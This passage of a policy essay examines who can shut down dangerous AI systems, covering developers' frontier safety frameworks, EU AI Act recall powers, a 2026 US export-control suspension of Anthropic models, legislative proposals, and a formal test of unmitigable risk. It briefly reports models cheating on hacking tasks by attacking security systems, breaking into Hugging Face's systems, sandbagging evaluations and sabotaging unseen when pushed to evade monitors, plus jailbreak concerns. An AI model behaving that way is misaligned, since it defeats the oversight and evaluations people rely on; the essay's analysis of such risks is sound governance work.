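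Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the post that introduced the rewrite. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic also doubted that a company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing a report by RAND, a US research organisation, that described the strongest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible". It also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety.

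According to the policy itself, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, shutting down even a dangerous model could leave the world less safe.

### The promise in the EU code of practice

Meta and Anthropic could rewrite these promises because the promises were voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which details duties under the EU AI Act, gives its signatories less freedom. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with the development, market release or use of a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. Because the measure covers use as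 well as release, a signatory must address a dangerous model already in service as well as hold back an unsafe new one.

The signatory still makes the judgement itself. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and Measure 4.2 relies on those definitions. California's SB 53 is similar. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer writes the framework and sets the thresholds. A regulator could therefore show more easily that a company broke its own rule than that the rule was too weak.

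Companies have begun to set out their legal commitments in documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. A company that weakens its voluntary policy still has to meet its duties under these laws.

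### What OpenAI did with a model it rated "Critical"

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

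| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused internal work that fell short of its new controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
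| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

The rating was only one reason for these pauses. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. The two-week pause followed that incident and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to secure its training environments.

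OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for pausing work inside the company faster than most outside bodies could. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The paper also estimates that OpenAI's expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

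It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused until they met those controls. OpenAI could argue that the duty did not yet apply, because it formally rated Astra Critical only on 1 September. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that rating and judged the safeguards sufficient in the same post. On that reading, the duty applied only once OpenAI was ready to release the model, and so had almost no effect. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework first, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

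The case for releasing Astra rested on several layers of protection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested, without its usual production safeguards, whether the models would cheat on very hard hacking tasks by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. For requests that Astra failed to refuse, OpenAI had other software to detect misuse and monitors to stop unauthorised actions. It also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

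However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, this ability weakens the monitoring on which the decision partly relied.

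OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, but its framework gave none of them a veto. OpenAI wrote the threshold, rated the model, chose the safeguards, decided they were sufficient and released the product, all within 27 days of its first public warning. Another company might have waited after seeing the same results. Because the framework sets no limit on residual risk, an outsider cannot show that either choice would break it.

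### Judging one's own product under competition

A developer has obvious reasons to find its own safeguards adequate. It has spent heavily on the model, its customers want it and its rivals may release theirs first. The frameworks make some allowance for these pressures. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These limits are sensible, but they still allow one company to do less because another was careless.

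Strict rules can make the problem worse. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund examined Anthropic's rewrite of its policy for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They report that Anthropic thought its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Federal agencies have the same incentive when they can avoid switching off a system by deciding that it is not high-impact.

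Williams and Freund are concerned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" under the new policy. Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters for judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. An outside party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not assess whether its decisions were right.

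Even basic facts about a company's internal checks can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view Anthropic's rewrite more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept and honoured its promise to pause, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause in the old policy that let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. That would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, because they value candour about limits over commitments that a company will not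 keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and that its new reports cover some models used only inside the company, which can be dangerous before any public release.

This defends Anthropic's honesty well but is a weak argument for leaving shutdown to developers. If the old promise would have failed under competitive pressure, a developer's judgement is least reliable when a dangerous model is also valuable. Williams and Freund partly concede this, since they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although they had doubted that it would ever pause. They also expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending deployment would provoke less reaction than an actual pause.

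Candid disclosure is more useful if someone other than the developer has the power to act on it. Anthropic largely agrees, writing in its policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which of their safety arguments were adequate. It adds that this might take the form of national regulation.

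## Shutdown by order of a public authority

People who neither built an AI system nor chose to use it often bear the worst of the harm. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, patients may have their operations cancelled. Those patients never agreed to the risk, and they cannot avoid it by switching to another developer's product. Economists call such harm an externality, and it is one of the usual reasons for letting governments take unsafe cars and medicines off the market.

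Competition strengthens the case for shutdown by public order. A company that withdraws a dangerous model on its own loses customers to rivals whose models may be no safer. An order that binds every company removes this disadvantage, and only a state can issue one.

Some developers now argue for legal mandates, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his later conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees about the race but questions whether the industry should police itself, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

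US state law does not yet fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that under California's SB 53, a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a system already in use and have no duty to mitigate it.

### What the EU AI Act lets authorities do

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, includes shutdown powers based on those in product safety law. Under product safety law, each member state has market surveillance authorities, which order dangerous toys to be removed from sale. A recall under the Act can also mean returning a system to its developer.

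Suppose the welfare agency is in an EU country. The Act lists tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so Article 20 applies to the tool's developer. If the developer has reason to think that the tool breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the agencies that use it. If the developer learns that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also immediately investigate the cause and inform the authority.

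A public authority can step in under Article 79, which covers any AI system and not only high-risk ones:

1. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it does not comply, the authority orders the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days.
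3. If the company fails to act adequately in that time, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country, withdraws it or recalls it.
4. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries take suitable measures too.

Under Article 81, if another country objects to the measure or the Commission thinks it breaches EU law, the Commission consults both sides and decides whether to uphold it within six months of the original notification. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the first country must withdraw the measure. For practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring, the deadlines shorten to 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

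The benefits tool could therefore be offline in one country within weeks while a neighbouring country kept using it for another six months. That delay is long if the tool is dangerous everywhere, but it protects the developer from a single authority that has misjudged the evidence.

A developer can declare that its system is not high-risk even though it falls within a listed use, much as US agencies relabelled their systems when faced with the federal deadline. Under Article 80, an EU authority that doubts the declaration can evaluate the system and order the developer to meet the high-risk rules. If the developer chose the label to avoid those rules, it faces a fine.

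### Systems that follow the rules and are still dangerous

Articles 20 and 79 allow an authority or a developer to remove a system that breaks the Act. But a system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous, like the benefits tool, which makes fifty wrong refusals a year.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems of this kind. After consulting the national body responsible for protecting fundamental rights, the authority can require the company to take all appropriate measures so that the system "no longer presents that risk". The authority may set the deadline, and the Commission then reviews whether the measure is justified.

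Article 82 is the closest thing in the Act to a rule on unmitigable risk. It does not mention withdrawal or recall, but a developer that cannot remove the risk can comply only by taking the system out of service. The wording is strict because it requires the developer to end the risk, not just reduce it to a tolerable level. An authority that applied it literally could shut down almost any system, so its effect depends largely on what authorities and courts consider "appropriate".

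For general-purpose models, the power belongs to the Commission. Under Article 93 it may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- apply mitigations, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer that fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

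The requirement of a "serious and substantiated" concern applies to mitigations but, oddly, not to withdrawal or recall, which are more drastic. The Commission would still need strong grounds for those, because EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. A developer that has signed the code of practice judges its own systemic risk under Measure 4.2, but the Commission can act under Article 93 when it disagrees.

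### When the EU powers apply

These are the dates in the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Articles 79 to 82 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 and the related fines | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 20, for listed uses such as benefits | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 20, for AI in products such as machinery | 2 August 2027 |

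In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 20, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and August 2028 for products. Article 20 may therefore apply later than the dates set in 2024. A postponement would also weaken Article 79 without amending it, because an authority evaluating a benefits tool would have few requirements to enforce until the high-risk ones apply.

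The 2024 text also exempts high-risk systems in use before August 2026 unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The welfare agency could have bought its tool in 2025 and kept it for five years before the requirements applied. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

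The United States has no comparable statute. Roll Call (2026) reported in early June that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Soon afterwards, his administration used export law to force two models offline.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the first public version of a group of models unusually skilled at finding security flaws, and its safeguards passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without some of those safeguards. Anthropic intended it for invited organisations that defend important computer systems.

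At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Export law can apply to people inside the country because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology may count as exporting it. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

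The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls to regulate a specific frontier model on national security grounds. It warns customers to look for software that calls the models indirectly or switches automatically to the newest one. Customers that move to another model might also have to validate it before using it. An operator can lose a system overnight because of a fault unrelated to its own use.

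### The government's ground and Anthropic's reply

The government cited national security. It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass the safeguards that stop them from helping with attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

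Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied to everyone.

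If Anthropic was right about the other models, taking Fable offline did little for security, because an attacker could have used one of them instead. However, Anthropic was partly guessing at the government's reasons. It believed a report it had reviewed was the basis for the order, but officials may have known more than they told the company. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in opposing the order. Outsiders had no good way to settle the dispute, which is a serious weakness in an order that, by Anthropic's account, affected hundreds of millions of people.

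### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter did not mention any change for Fable, and that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable began returning the next day.

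Anthropic announced several commitments at the same time, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes:

- giving federal authorities frontier models before release, so that they can test them for weaknesses;
- assigning research teams of its own staff to the government's concerns;
- working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

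Anthropic presented these as its own plans, so it is unclear which of them the government had required. It is also unclear what made the models acceptable. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, in which case the risk was never unmitigable, or the government may have decided to tolerate the weakness.

The order led to a suspension, although Stan and Anthropic both used the word "recall". During the talks, officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns. No safety statute was involved, and the directive did not require Anthropic to retire or delete either model. Export law was a poor fit for the stated danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied by offering Fable only to Americans, and an American criminal could still have used the same jailbreak.

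The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, criticised the use of "potentially legally questionable authorities" that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. It wanted legislation to fix this as soon as possible. Anthropic made a similar request, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

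The order also influenced a company it did not name. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI almost certainly had in mind what had just happened to its rival, and a request made in those circumstances is difficult to refuse. A statute that governed only formal orders would not address this kind of pressure.

### Proposals for a power in US law

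Anthropic made its own proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei. The essay compared frontier models to aircraft, which a US regulator must certify, and called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, its release should be "blocked or reversed". Reversing a release means removing a model that people already use, so this power would cover a case like Fable's.

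Anthropic's company page *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds penalties tied to worldwide revenue. OpenAI's plan was weaker on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a deployment.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, and waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would let states go further than federal law in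 most areas.

Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it promised to try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait Amodei proposed for everyone is at least four times as long as the one his company adopted alone. This fits the argument about competition, since a long delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must accept it too.

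Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

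Under the bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, including after release. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

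| Proposal | Before release | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June essay | Outside testing; government may block release | Government may reverse a release |
| Amodei's November essay | Government may block training or release | Removal is not among the powers that VandeHei and Allen describe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, then federal approval | Lifelong monitoring, removal of dangerous capabilities, destruction of superintelligence |

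Only the Sanders and Casar bill explicitly provides for permanently ending a system. Its sponsors' summary does not explain how the agency would decide that a system meets the definition, or how a developer could contest the decision. Those omissions matter because some people would argue that existing models already match humans across a broad range of tasks, and a mistaken decision could not be reversed once the system was destroyed.

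The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders justifies the bill partly by pointing to promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and argues that none of the companies took meaningful steps to honour them. This is a little harsh on OpenAI, which paused some training in August 2026, but Anthropic and Meta later rewrote their promises, which supports the general complaint.

Neither plan is law. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, though the White House might still be unenthusiastic about a bill.

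### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the makers of many small custom models could not.

The objection is persuasive against testing and auditing requirements that apply to everyone. But Anthropic's June framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. If the November plan keeps those limits, most of the firms Sacks is worried about would be exempt. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, has a computing threshold ten times higher.

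Exempting small developers creates another problem. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Congress can spare small companies the cost of routine testing and still let an authority stop a small model that proves dangerous. Sacks's argument about fixed costs does not count against that power, because it costs a developer little until an authority uses it.

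### Political misuse

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. The administration that issued the June order was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In March the department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly.

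This does not prove the order was retaliation. In April, Anthropic itself had called an earlier Mythos model too risky to distribute widely because of its hacking skills, so officials had a plausible reason to worry about a public version. But a company cannot easily tell a safety order from a political one when the letter gives no details.

The government issued the June order without a statute, and therefore without a published test or an independent assessment. Amodei's June proposal would let the government act only on four dangers, require it to take account of an outside assessment and add protections against favouritism. The EU procedure lets other countries and the Commission object. These are improvements, but a new US statute would restrain the government much less if officials could still use export law whenever the statutory process was inconvenient, so Congress would need to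 limit that route as well.

### Limited reach abroad

No state can shut down every dangerous model. The June order worked worldwide because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on its servers and can cut off customers' access to them. The same order would not have stopped a Chinese developer, or anyone who had already downloaded a model's weights. The EU can keep a foreign model off its own market, but the developer can still supply it elsewhere.

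Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He has proposed a deal with China that would require testing before release and allow the two countries to pause development together if the risks became too high. He would also restrict China's access to chips. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a tension between these aims, because China has less reason to make a deal if it expects the United States to hold it back anyway. Even friendly governments disagree about definitions and scope, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies as a significant obstacle to past legislation.

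How much this objection matters depends on the harm. It hardly applies to the benefits tool, whose wrong refusals all occur in the country that would order the shutdown. It is strongest for a hacking model when criminals can get an equally good one from abroad. If the domestic model is months ahead of any other, a national order can still give hospitals and software companies those months to fix their systems.

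### Thin technical grounds

Officials may also shut down the wrong system, or the right one for a bad reason. Amodei concedes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information they need. The developer has the test results and the staff who understand them, and a public authority that relies on the developer for both provides little independent check. Outside testers and evaluators inside the company would help if they report to the authority as well as to the developer.

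An authority that waits for certainty may act too late, so it is reasonable to accept weaker evidence for a short suspension than for a permanent closure. If the June order was a mistake, customers lost two models for about 18 days, which is much less harmful than a mistaken order to destroy the models would have been.

But even a short suspension needs a standard that some models can meet. If Anthropic is right that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, finding one cannot be enough to suspend a model, or the government would have to suspend them all. The authority has to decide how severe a jailbreak must be, and how much it adds to what attackers can already do. The common severity scale that Anthropic promised to develop could help the authority judge severity, but if the companies write the scale, the government would still have to choose the point at which a model must go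 offline.

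## When a risk counts as unmitigable

An operator, a developer and a public authority can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its risk is unmitigable, because the word has at least three meanings:

- no measure exists that would reduce the risk enough;
- no measure would reduce it enough within the time and cost allowed;
- the measures that a rule requires are not in place by its deadline.

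An invented example shows how much these can differ. A hospital uses an AI triage tool to sort 100,000 cases a year into urgent and non-urgent. The tool misses 400 urgent cases a year, the tolerance is 200, and the hospital has three months to act. A software update would be ready in time but would cut the misses only to 250. Nurses could cut them to 150 by rereading every case the tool marks non-urgent, but the hospital would need a year to hire and train them. The hospital has already finished all the testing, training and paperwork the rules require.

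| Meaning of "unmitigable" | Verdict on the tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No measure exists | Mitigable | Rereading by nurses would cut the misses to 150 |
| No measure works within the time and cost allowed | Unmitigable | The best the hospital can do in three months is 250 |
| Required measures are missing at the deadline | The tool may stay | The hospital has completed every required step |

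If the hospital had not finished its impact assessment, the last verdict would be the opposite, with the same number of missed patients.

OMB's April 2026 deadline concerned only whether the required measures were in place. OMB separately requires agencies to stop using an AI system where mitigation "is not possible", but does not specify whether they may take time and cost into account. If they could not, almost no risk would be unmitigable, since somebody can usually propose a fix that needs another year or another hundred staff. A deadline for required measures is easier to enforce, but in this case it would leave the tool running with twice the tolerated number of misses. A test that includes time and cost avoids both problems, provided that someone specifies the time and cost in numbers.

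### A formal test

Let T be the tolerance and t the time allowed. For each feasible mitigation m that is available by t, let R(m) be the residual risk with m in place. The risk is unmitigable if even the smallest R(m) is above the tolerance:

min R(m) > T, over every feasible m available by t

With three months allowed, the smallest R(m) for the triage tool is 250, which is above the limit of 200, so the risk is unmitigable. Allowing a year lowers it to 150, which makes the risk mitigable. More time or money can only add to the available measures, so it cannot make a mitigable risk unmitigable.

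Each m can be a package of measures, such as the software update together with the extra nurses. Shutdown cannot be on the list, because a tool that is switched off misses nobody, so every risk would be mitigable. Partial shutdown is harder to classify. Suppose the hospital limits the tool to 10,000 simple cases, of which it misses 40. The tool meets its limit of 200, but staff have to sort the other 90,000 cases, and if they miss 3 in every 1,000, they miss 270. The hospital misses 310 urgent cases in total, more than if it had updated the tool and kept using it for everyone. Under a rule that counts only the tool's own errors, the partial shutdown would still count as mitigation.

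The list of measures also depends on who draws it up, because the hospital can hire nurses but only the developer can retrain the model. Either could honestly report that it had run out of options while the other still had some.

R(m) and T must also be in the same units, and for frontier models they often are not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, using capability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold alone cannot show whether the remaining risk is too high.

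### Who sets the tolerance and the time

In older industries, a public body usually decides how much risk is tolerable. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit, not the airlines or manufacturers. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the tolerability of risk as central to its decision-making framework.

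AI has few numbers like these, and NIST declines to set any. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) notes that Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article gives no figure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept, but finds that developers set it implicitly through the safeguards they choose, in a way that most outsiders cannot interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, and the evaluation called for a stated maximum probability and severity instead.

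In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that researchers and civil society assess how severe the harms to society are, regulators decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers keep their models below that level. They also want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict, so a threshold defined only as "acceptable" harm would be too vague.

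Whether a risk counts as unmitigable can depend as much on the time allowed to fix it as on the tolerance. Anthropic took less than three weeks to fix the bypass that prompted the June 2026 order. If that risk ever exceeded the tolerance, it was unmitigable on the evening the order arrived but mitigable by the end of the month.

A longer deadline has a cost, because people may be harmed while everyone waits. Suppose staff without the triage tool would miss 300 urgent cases a year. The hospital's choices for the first year look like this:

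| What the hospital does | Urgent cases missed in the first year |
|---|---|
| Closes the tool at once | 300 |
| Keeps it running and updates it after three months | About 288 |
| Suspends it for three months, then restarts it with the update | About 263 |

Suspension is the best option because the tool performs worse than staff before the update and better after it. A rule that allows only closure or another extension would exclude it. Suspension also gives the developer less reason to keep promising a fix within a month, because its product stays offline until the fix works.

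### Fixed limits and comparisons with the fallback

A fixed limit of 200 missed cases a year would require the hospital to shut down the updated tool, which would still miss 250. The fallback is staff, who would miss 300, so shutting down the tool would mean 50 more missed cases a year. A rule that compares the tool with its fallback would therefore not require the shutdown.

This is a strong argument for comparing a system with its alternatives. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) makes a similar case for complex models in engineering, where too much pessimism blocks useful technology and too much optimism makes catastrophic failures more likely. Its measure of risk includes a model's benefits, so engineers can compare the model with the alternatives. European transport regulation also has a comparative rule, known by the French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as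 safe overall as existing ones.

However, the 250 patients whom the tool misses include some whom staff would have caught. For example, the tool might catch 150 of the 300 patients whom staff would miss, but miss 100 whom they would have caught. The hospital would then have to tell those 100 that it kept the tool for the sake of other people. Many people would accept this, as they do for medicines, but comparing the totals is not enough to decide whether it is fair.

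Comparing the tool with its fallback also gives the hospital a bad incentive, because the tool looks safer as the fallback gets worse. If the hospital stops training nurses in triage and they come to miss 450 cases a year, even the original tool, which misses 400, passes. The hospital can guard against this by measuring staff performance before it introduces the tool and using that figure as the baseline.

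Developers of frontier models often compare a new model's risk with a baseline and call the difference its marginal risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the baseline varies by company and may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous models or its competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing because the baseline rises too. If each of five releases is 10% riskier than the last, no single increase looks alarming, but the fifth release is 61% riskier than the model the company started from. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for models with published weights, which the developer cannot take back.

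Comparing a system's risk with that of its alternatives works better for the hospital than for a hacking model. Either the tool or the staff handles each patient, so the hospital replaces one set of errors with another. Criminals can use every model on the market, so the risks can add up. If ten developers each argue that their model adds little to what the other nine already offer, all ten models stay online without anyone having assessed their combined risk.

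British safety engineering combines a limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the method to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the method as dividing risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

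Whether a measure is reasonably practicable depends on how the risk compares with the effort of removing it. HSE takes this test from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner of a risk can stop adding measures once their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Suppose a regulator put the top region for triage tools at more than 500 misses a year and the bottom one at fewer than 50. The updated tool misses 250, so it would be in the middle. The hospital could keep it, but would have to consider the extra nurses. If they cost £4 million a year and prevented 100 misses, each prevented miss would cost £40,000. To decline to hire them, the hospital would have to show that this cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm, which it probably could not do if a missed case often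 meant a death. This seems a better rule for the hospital than a strict limit of 200 or a comparison with its staff, because it requires the hospital to keep improving a tool that is already better than the alternative.

### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

The hospital's figure of 250 missed cases a year with the updated tool is an estimate from a test. Suppose the hospital ran the tool on 20,000 past cases with known outcomes, and it missed 50 urgent ones. That is a rate of 250 per 100,000, but chance could have made the result too high or too low, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 186 to 330. If the hospital tested 100,000 past cases and found 250 misses, the interval would narrow to between 220 and 283.

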